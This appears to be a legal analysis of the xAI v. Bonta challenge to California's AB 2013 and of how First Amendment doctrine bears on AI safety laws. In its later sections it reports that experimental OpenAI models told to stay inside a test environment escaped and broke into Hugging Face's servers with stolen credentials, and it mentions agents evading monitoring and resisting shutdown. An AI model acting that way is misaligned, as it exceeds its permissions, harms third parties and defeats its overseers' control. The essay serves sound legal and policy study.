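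AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will find it much harder to show that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

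Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. Because AB 2013 requires companies to speak to the public, he started from strict scrutiny, then asked whether the summaries were commercial speech and therefore subject to a more lenient test.

Commercial speech usually proposes a transaction, which a list of datasets doesn't do. But the Ninth Circuit had extended the category to required statements that inform people about a product they are buying or might buy. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), for example, it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers explain their prices. Bernal thought AB 2013 was similar because customers could use the summaries to choose between models. Someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model had been trained on enough medical data to be reliable.

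xAI argued that California's real aim was to change what models say by exposing the data behind them. It cited a phrase from the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law's text suggested a plan to influence outputs. He accepted that some customers might avoid a model because they thought its sources were politically slanted, but he considered them entitled to do so.

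He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to call the required information factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* review requires. But the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 does not correct an advertisement. He therefore applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

That choice is debatable. In a 2019 case about cell phone warnings, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California, held that *Zauderer* review does not depend on preventing deception. But Bernal could point to *Stolfi*, in which the same court applied intermediate scrutiny to Oregon's price reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a wider disagreement among judges. Some treat *Zauderer* as the ordinary test for compelled commercial speech, while others treat it as an exception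 to *Central Hudson* and sometimes skip it if a law can survive *Central Hudson*'s stricter test anyway.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal did not believe xAI's suggestion that no customer would find the summaries useful. But he thought later evidence might show that they did little to help people make important decisions, or that the law demanded more than customers needed. So xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about its industry.

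xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that it took the company's trade secrets without compensation, but neither argument persuaded him at this stage. He acknowledged that "high-level summary" was not entirely clear by itself, but noted that a precise list of topics follows it.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit as No. 26-1591. Bernal paused his own proceedings in the meantime, so the two sides have not developed the evidence that he thought might change the result. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

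One of xAI's better arguments concerns the burden of proof. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company says that California put forward only one interest, "consumer curiosity", that Bernal agreed this was not enough, and that he then speculated that the state might come up with something better. *Central Hudson* requires the government to justify a law, and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) held that if the government would bear that burden at trial, it also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. If Bernal could not tell whether AB 2013 passed the test, his uncertainty arguably should have counted against the state.

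California answers that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model, which goes beyond satisfying curiosity. Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state also argues that the summaries help users work out where a model's biases and limitations come from. That argument carries some risk, since xAI claims that California was targeting bias all along.

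xAI set out its theory of compelled speech at greater length in the Oregon drug-price case, where it supported the manufacturers' request for Supreme Court review. In the *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), written by Erin Murphy and other lawyers for the company, it argues that a state may sometimes make a business add facts to an advertisement it has chosen to run. But a company that is saying nothing has no commercial speech to regulate, so an order to start talking is simply compelled speech. The brief cites the Supreme Court's statement in *Hurley*, the parade case, that the right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions. That passage helps xAI less than the brief suggests, because the Court made an exception for factual disclosures in commercial advertising, and whether the exception extends to disclosures like these is what the parties dispute.

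The main reply comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It makes several points:

- xAI relies on a Supreme Court opinion that, in xAI's telling, "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction. The Court had written "usually defined".
- A company's wish to stay silent can't settle the matter. A drug manufacturer has no commercial reason to list dangerous interactions, which is why the government requires it to.
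- AB 2013 does not ask for the datasets themselves or for source code. The group compares the summary to an ingredient label, and notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when he was arguing about trade secrets.

xAI also tries to distinguish *Stolfi*. Oregon's manufacturers report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes a developer address the public itself. The group responds that Oregon publishes the reports anyway, apart from trade secrets, which makes the difference fairly thin.

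Other briefs supporting California focus on why outsiders need the information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products circulate. The institute is a free speech organization, so its support weakens any suggestion that AB 2013 divides free speech advocates from regulators. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model is trained on questions later used to test it.

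The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which joined the researchers, also gives a safety reason. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) suggests that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't check whether a developer has done this. AB 2013's question about data cleaning might reveal some of this. But a developer could probably answer it with something like "we filtered harmful material", from which a weapons expert would learn very little.

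The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is relevant because the statute requires developers' summaries to include the 12 topics but does not limit them to those topics. The court had not ruled as of November 28.

The Supreme Court may change the law before or after that ruling. On June 22 it asked the federal government for its views on *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug manufacturers' petition against *Stolfi*. Morgan (2026) notes that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions each term and takes it as a sign of interest, in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. The manufacturers ask whether a reporting requirement faces only intermediate scrutiny, and survives that scrutiny, whenever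 it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026)). If the justices answered no, Bernal's reasoning about commercial speech would lose much of its support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the Ninth Circuit's older rulings would be enough to uphold AB 2013 without *Stolfi*.

### Why the precedents point both ways

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on disclosure is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, most of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number. The Court ruled 5–4 for the centers. The majority declined to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is controversial and because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own. It also said that California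 could have run its own publicity campaign. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact, the Court rejected that rule too, because the state had not shown a real problem and the notice could drown out a center's own message. But the majority said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld a Berkeley rule that made cell phone retailers tell customers that carrying a phone in a pants or shirt pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court reasoned that the statement was literally true and did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy", even though people disagree about the danger. Judge Friedland, dissenting in part, thought that true sentences could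 still give customers the unproven impression that phones were unsafe.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California over a law that made large social media companies report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but found that a platform's reasons for its policies were "different in character and kind". A platform with no rule against "hate speech" would have to describe its practices in the state's vocabulary, and would thereby reveal an opinion on a divisive subject. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that X would probably win.

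The same court had reached a similar result a month earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a different case from the 2025 ruling on personalized feeds. California's children's design law required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. Businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish them. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" what might harm a child. It left most of the law's other provisions for the trial court to reconsider, and Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California’s Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) reported that the law was back before the appeals court in January.

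In August 2026, a federal court dismissed X's suit against a New York social media reporting law similar to the one California lost in *X Corp.* Federal courts in New York do not have to follow that decision because they are bound by the Second Circuit's rulings. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit treated a requirement to state the terms on which a company provides its services as factual and uncontroversial. The dismissal does not weaken *X Corp.* within the Ninth Circuit, so California can't rely on it to revive its own reporting law.

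Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires resemble those in *CTIA*. The dates when a developer collected its data, for example, are facts about a product, and reporting them doesn't require adopting an opinion. The two questions about purpose, which xAI has singled out, are closer to *X Corp.* Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of routine cleaning, but a developer that removed or kept racist forums on principle would be explaining an editorial policy. If a court accepts that selecting training data is an editorial choice, it should be more skeptical of these two questions than of the other ten. The burden is light, though, because the statute requires only a high-level summary and doesn't supply any contested categories.

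### One chatbot, three required statements

Suppose a state wants every chatbot's developer to post a statement about its model. It could start with the sources of the training data:

"We trained this model on public web pages, books licensed from publishers, and conversations with our users."

The developer can check this statement against its own records, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. It should get *Zauderer* review under *CTIA*, though it would get *Central Hudson* review under Bernal's approach. The requirement would have a good chance of surviving either test unless the state made the disclosure intrusive. In *American Beverage v. San Francisco* (2019), for example, the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to fill 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks.

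A statement about known biases is harder to classify:

"This model has the following known biases."

If the law defines bias as a difference in measured error rates, the developer might write that the model got 9% of test questions wrong in Spanish and 3% in English, which is still a statement of fact. Similarly, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would be biased about weekends in a way unrelated to politics. But if the law requires disclosure of "political and social biases", the developer has to decide whether its model is slanted on gun control or is accurately reporting the research. A court would probably see this as the kind of opinion that California demanded in *X Corp.* and apply strict scrutiny. A more technical measure won't always solve the problem, because a rule that developers must report how often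 a model criticizes each party could imply that an unbiased model would criticize them equally.

The state could also require a statement about the risk to democracy:

"This model may endanger democracy by spreading misinformation."

The warning combines a prediction with a value judgment, and many developers would deny it. A court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and rule against the state, because the state could publish the warning itself. If each developer wrote its own assessment of the risk, it would not have to repeat the state's words. But *NetChoice v. Bonta* suggests that strict scrutiny would still apply, since the developer would still have to give an opinion on a subject the state had chosen.

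A legislature worried about elections could get much of what it wants by asking a narrower question, such as how many accounts the developer closed last year for using the model to impersonate a candidate. If the legislature clearly defines "impersonate," the company can answer with a number from its records, and the public can decide what that number means for democracy.

### Would ordinary product labels be at risk?

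Critics of the lawsuit worry about its effect on other disclosure laws. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and struck it down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including state laws that make developers publish safety frameworks, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Sokhansanj thinks the same logic could reach financial, environmental, and health and safety rules.

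A company that sells frozen pizza without advertising it as healthy isn't misleading anyone about saturated fat. If a state can require factual disclosures only to correct a company's own misleading advertising, then requiring this company to print the fat content on the box looks like compelled speech too.

The fear is probably exaggerated for familiar labels. xAI concedes in its Supreme Court brief that health and safety warnings may have a historical claim to lenient review, and in *NIFLA* the Court took care to reassure those who write ordinary disclosure rules. Labels on new products are at greater risk because they have no such history. Transformer also quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the nonprofit's brief, who thinks xAI's chances of winning are "probably pretty low" but that a win would have serious consequences.

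xAI has a fair complaint about the opposite extreme. If the state needs only to show that customers lack some information about a product, it could make Rolex explain its prices, or Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag. The brief quotes Brett Kavanaugh's warning, from his time as an appeals court judge, that there would be "no end" to what states could demand. Kavanaugh wrote this in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a case about labels showing which country meat came from. He thought that consumers' interest in knowing was not enough, but he still voted to uphold the labels, partly because such labels have a long history and support American producers. A state defending AB 2013 could similarly point to interests beyond curiosity, such as a hospital's need to know whether a model trained on patients' records.

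A different objection is that requiring companies to report on contested subjects can change their speech without the state ordering any change, even when the reports are accurate. A platform that must tell an attorney general how it handles hate speech knows that the office can investigate it and that journalists and advertisers may read the answer. Many companies would rather adopt the policy the state seems to expect than report that they have none. The letters from attorneys general about chatbot answers create much the same pressure.

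AB 2013 exerts little pressure of this kind because it does not ask whether a developer removed misinformation or balanced its political sources. If California later added a question about what steps developers had taken to remove "extremist" data, some developers would remove it to have something to report, and *X Corp.* would be a strong precedent against the question. The Ninth Circuit can follow *X Corp.* and still uphold a requirement to name a dataset's sources.

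xAI could also win on narrower grounds that would threaten fewer laws. If the court held that AB 2013 takes trade secrets, a legislature could let companies withhold information that would really help a competitor. If it held that "high-level summary" is too vague, a legislature could state exactly how much detail it wants.

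## Six possible alignment requirements tested against the First Amendment

California's AB 2013 only requires a developer to describe its training data. An alignment requirement usually goes further by making the developer test the model or change how it behaves. Whether such a law survives a First Amendment challenge depends on four questions: whether it regulates speech, whose speech that is, whether the rule depends on content or viewpoint, and which level of review applies. Courts have decided very little about such laws, so the answers below are predictions.

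| Requirement | Does it regulate speech, and whose? | Content or viewpoint? | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Yes, the developer's | Content | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, but strict scrutiny for required opinions | Mostly survives |
| Test for dangerous capabilities and report privately | The report is the developer's speech; the testing is mostly conduct | Content | The same, perhaps applied more leniently | Survives if the reports are factual |
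| Refuse detailed help with mass-casualty weapons | Probably, the users' right to receive answers and perhaps the developer's speech | Content | Strict scrutiny | A narrow version survives |
| Prevent replies that encourage suicide | Probably, as for weapons | Content | Strict scrutiny | Survives for children, uncertain for adults |
| Make agents obey shutdown commands and permissions | Barely | Neither | Ordinary review, or intermediate scrutiny at most | Survives |
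| Train the model on values written by the state | Yes, the developer's, and the users' right to receive answers | Viewpoint | Strict scrutiny, if the court applies a test at all | Fails |

### Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million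 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Incident reports are the easiest part to defend, because they record what happened and when. The framework is harder to defend, because a developer that considers AI catastrophes science fiction would argue that the state is making it discuss a danger it doesn't believe in. It would cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to give opinions on what might harm a child.

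California has a good argument that SB 53 differs from the children's law, which required companies to judge whether other people's content was harmful. SB 53 mostly requires a company to explain how it tests and secures its own product. A skeptical developer can write that it considers the risk tiny and explain why. Atkinson and colleagues add that a transparency report doesn't make a model carry anyone else's message, so the usual compelled speech cases fit it poorly. But Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works, and a safety framework contains some of each.

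SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban applies outside advertising, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements don't lose protection just because they are false. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect an executive whose prediction turns out wrong. A developer that lied about its test results would have a much weaker defense.

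The duty to follow the framework mainly regulates conduct. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). However, penalties for broken commitments may indirectly affect speech, because a company that fears them has a reason to publish a vaguer framework.

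### Testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting in private

A state could require developers to test whether a new model can, for example, break into a computer network without help, and to send the results only to a government office. SB 53 already does a little of this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries out of public records. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to demand safety test results from developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

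Running the tests is mostly conduct, even though a test of a language model consists of questions and answers. The report is compelled speech, but the public never sees it, so nobody can mistake it for the company's own message. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit let the Securities and Exchange Commission require an investment manager to report its holdings, partly because the agency was the only audience.

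Confidentiality may not be enough in California, since the children's law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* faced strict scrutiny even with it. Requiring measurements is safer than requiring judgments. A developer could report the fact that its model completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins, and officials could then judge for themselves whether the model is an unacceptable threat to the power grid.

Private reporting also creates an opportunity for jawboning. An office that receives unpublished results every few months has many chances to call a developer and suggest changes, including changes to model answers that have nothing to do with safety. A legislature could reduce this risk by limiting the reports to listed capabilities and requiring officials to record their requests.

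### Refusing detailed help with mass-casualty weapons

A law requiring models to refuse detailed help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would be harder to defend than a reporting duty, because it would forbid answers on a particular subject. It would not discriminate by viewpoint, since it would apply regardless of the user's views on these weapons. But if chatbot output is protected, the state would have to show that the rule falls within an exception or satisfies strict scrutiny.

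*Rice v. Paladin*, the case about a manual for contract killers, is the obvious precedent for an exception. A hired killer followed the manual closely when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. The Fourth Circuit held that detailed instructions can amount to aiding a murder, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect such help merely because it is given in words. The court also warned that the First Amendment may bar liability when a publisher only foresees that someone could misuse its information. Similarly, federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A developer whose chatbot answers an anonymous question about chemistry usually has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

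*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful to the state. An American group wanted to teach two organizations that the United States had designated as terrorist, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute made it a crime to give such organizations training or expert advice. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute restricted what the group could say and reviewed it under a demanding standard, but upheld it 6–3. The Court deferred to the government's view that even peaceful help frees up resources for violence.

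Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that either organization was about to attack the United States. They conclude that a risk can be compelling before it has materialized, and that AI help with biological weapons would fit *Holder* better than the more abstract risk of losing control of AI. But they don't mention that the Court upheld a ban only on help that people give in coordination with a group they know is on the list, and stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. A rule for chatbots would apply to every user, almost none of whom are terrorists.

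That leaves strict scrutiny, which a narrow rule would probably survive. The rule could cover step-by-step instructions for making or spreading listed agents but exempt the history of chemical warfare and the biology taught in universities. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing the risk categories that developers use in their own safety policies. They cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court said a narrowly tailored law doesn't have to be perfectly tailored.

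The hardest objection is that much of the information is already in textbooks, which no state proposes to ban. The state would have to show that a chatbot adds something, for instance by correcting a novice's mistakes one at a time, which a book can't do. An experiment comparing novices who have a chatbot with novices who have only the internet would be much better evidence than a legislator's prediction.

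### Preventing replies that encourage suicide

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs by imitating human conversation. A company may not operate one unless it has a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol's details. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

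The requirement to have a protocol is easier to defend than a fine for every bad reply, because the company chooses the method and one failure doesn't prove a violation. But the protocol's purpose is to stop certain content, so a court that considered the replies protected would probably apply strict scrutiny.

A Minnesota case shows how difficult that could be. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves, and two of them did. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned "advising" or "encouraging" suicide, because they could apply to people who merely expressed support for someone's choice. It upheld the ban on "assisting" a suicide, which can include giving instructions. A chatbot company could argue that if the state can't punish deliberate encouragement,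 it can't punish the company for encouragement nobody intended.

The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and it matters less for children, whose well-being is a compelling interest. A duty to stop chatbots from urging children to kill themselves should survive. A duty to keep chatbots from giving suicidal adults instructions for killing themselves should also survive, since it is close to the ban on assisting suicide that the Minnesota court upheld. The crisis referral is compelled speech, but a phone number is factual, and suicide prevention is far less divisive than abortion, the subject of the notice in *NIFLA*.

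SB 243's broad phrase "suicide content" is more of a problem for adults. Read literally, it could cover a conversation about *Hamlet*, advice for a widow whose husband killed himself, or an explanation of California's own law allowing terminally ill adults to obtain life-ending drugs. A court might avoid the problem by reading the phrase to mean content that promotes or assists suicide, though the legislature could have written that narrower definition itself.

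### Making agents stop and keep to their permissions

A legislature could require an agent to stop when an authorized person tells it to, and not to use accounts, files or networks without permission. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why it might. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills. According to KQED, it had told them to hack but not to leave the testing environment or break into another company's servers. The models left the environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials among other things.

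Using a stolen password doesn't express an opinion, and the agent's commands are no more speech than the automated trades in *Vartuli*. A court would probably treat the rule like other safety regulation, which needs only a rational basis. If the court applied intermediate scrutiny, the state could cite actual break-ins.

Mark and Scher raise the best counterargument, although they support regulation. Language models act by producing text, and training meant to change one behavior can change others. They cite a study in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. If training an agent to accept shutdown also made it more deferential to the police in political discussions, the developer could argue that a rule about conduct had altered its speech.

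The developer would have to prove this happened. Even then, the state might reply that the developer could have complied without retraining the model. A separate program can cut off an agent's network access or end its session without affecting what the model says about the police.

The rule should still cover only what the agent does, such as disabling its off switch, and not what it writes. A law against a model writing an essay that argues people should not switch off advanced AI would be viewpoint discrimination. A state can also require an agent to get its owner's approval before posting online, but it can't require the mayor's approval before the agent criticizes the mayor.

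### Training a model on the state's values

A state could write its own training constitution and order every developer to use it. The document might tell models to respect lawful authority and promote social harmony. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a version of this policy, requiring services to uphold "core socialist values". When users asked the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to criticize the Communist Party, it suggested that they "talk about something else". Mark and Scher use this as their example of true AI censorship.

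An American law of this kind would almost certainly fail. It would replace principles the developer's staff had chosen and change the model's answers on every subject the new principles covered. Under *Barnette*, officials may not prescribe what is orthodox, and under *Moody* they may not rebalance private speech. The state also has an obvious alternative, which is to publish its constitution and train a public model on it.

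The state's best response would be Salib's theory that a model's output is no one's speech, but even under that theory the First Amendment would apply because of the burden on users.

Even a more modest law that required only values everyone accepts, such as honesty, would meet disagreement when applied to disputed questions, such as why the police stop some drivers more than others. The legislature would do better to identify the specific act that worries it. A rule that "the agent may not falsify its activity logs" covers a large part of what safety researchers mean by honesty, and developers of any politics could follow it without changing their opinions.

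### A license before release

Some proposals would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Mark and Scher compare this to how federal agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, where the company must show that its product is safe. But there is no free speech right to sell an untested drug, and licenses to speak are among the oldest restrictions that First Amendment law guards against. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), which Barthold cites, the Supreme Court sided with a union leader who spoke to Texas oil workers without the license that state law required.

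If a license for AI models restricts speech, it is an administrative prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, it then needs four safeguards, which come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

The encryption export rules that Bernstein challenged lacked the first and third. Congress could easily write both into a statute. Promptness is harder to guarantee, because thorough tests take time and a model may be out of date within months. Mark and Scher worry that agency procedures are too slow for AI. The burden of proof is also awkward, because drug and aircraft regulators put it on the company.

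Mark and Scher think a content-neutral license would not need these safeguards. That goes somewhat too far. In the case they rely on, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court still required standards clear enough to control officials' discretion. Content neutrality is also hard to achieve. An agency that checks whether a model gives instructions for making a virus has to read its answers, and Mark and Scher concede that a court may well find such a test content-based.

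A licensing requirement that depended on a short list of measured capabilities and allowed quick review by a judge would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. One that let officials refuse any model they considered contrary to the public interest would have the same defect as the encryption rules.

Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to justify. The closest precedent Mark and Scher offer is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that information capable of ending all life could also end free speech. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

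Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. The government has had better evidence since one company's agents broke into Hugging Face. But it would still have to prove that publishing a particular paper would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and the break-in doesn't prove that.

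### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban some AI models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Penalties described in the summary include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Congress has not passed the bill.

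The bill as introduced would cover more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. By their description, the ban would already cover leading models.

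The bill faces more obvious obstacles than the First Amendment. A ban on building a system with certain capabilities regulates what the system can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. A court that followed *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny, and preventing the disempowerment of humanity is plainly a substantial interest.

But a content-neutral ban can still be too broad. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied to a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. It still struck the law down because it closed off a main source of news and debate to prevent a much narrower kind of harm. If the superintelligence bill removed the chatbots that people now use to write and find information, users could make a similar argument. The government would answer that less capable models remained available, which would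 be a stronger argument if the ban covered only future systems well beyond today's.

The ban on possession would be the most vulnerable part if courts decided that weights are speech. A university group could face prosecution for keeping a copy of a model it studies and never runs outside its laboratory. But a scientist who only publishes a paper on faster training has not developed or possessed a system, so a court would probably read the ban to exclude the paper.

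### Vague words and measurable standards

The superintelligence bill also illustrates the problem of vagueness, which is separate from whether a law restricts speech. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair warning of what it forbids and to limit officials' discretion over whom to punish. Courts apply these requirements more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who can't tell what is forbidden will avoid legal speech too. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending minors "indecent" material online, partly because of this effect.

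Reason notes that the superintelligence bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It also asks what the bill means by "greatly." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on certain well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. Engineers who could face prison would want to know whether a doubling counts as "greatly."

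A duty to make models "aligned" would be worse, because an official could choose among the word's meanings after seeing a model's answers. One researcher may call a model aligned if it does what its user wants, another if it follows its developer's principles, and a third if it serves humanity even when the user and the developer object. "Harmful" has a similar defect, since officials disagree about whether a reply that helps a teenager find an abortion clinic is harmful.

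A general term doesn't always make a law unconstitutionally vague. In *Holder* the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to words such as "training" and "expert advice" because the plaintiffs' plans clearly fell within them. But a measurable standard is much better. A legislature might require that a model give a usable method in response to no more than one in 1,000 requests for help making listed nerve agents, or that an agent stop within five seconds of an authorized command in 999 of 1,000 trials. A developer can run these tests before release, officials have to treat two companies with the same score alike, and a judge can see how little other speech the rule affects.

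If the state publishes every test question, developers can train their models to pass without making them safer. It could instead publish the subjects, sample questions and scoring rules but keep the actual questions secret, as examiners do. Deciding what counts as a "usable method" also requires expert judgment. A requirement can be measurable and still be unconstitutional because of its purpose, such as a requirement that models praise the governor in 95% of relevant answers.

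### Using general law: California's suit against OpenAI

States can sometimes use existing law instead of passing a new AI statute. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

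KQED reported that the attack fell outside California's AI law, SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently hurt no one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside certain tests and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

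Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Its public response did not mention the First Amendment, and it does not appear to have raised a speech defense in this case so far.

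Such a defense would be weak against most of the suit. Securing a test environment is conduct, and requiring it doesn't change any message. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards does concern speech, but the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. OpenAI could reply that its statements about AI safety contributed to a public debate. Nike made that argument about its statements on factory conditions, and California's highest court rejected it in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers.

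Speech will matter more in other cases. Eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to Boone, the states accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves. Florida's attorney general had already sued under the state's consumer-protection law. A state can't avoid the First Amendment by using a general statute if the violation consists of what a chatbot said. The Supreme Court made this point in *Holder*, where the statute covered many kinds of support but applied to the plaintiffs because of what they wanted to teach.

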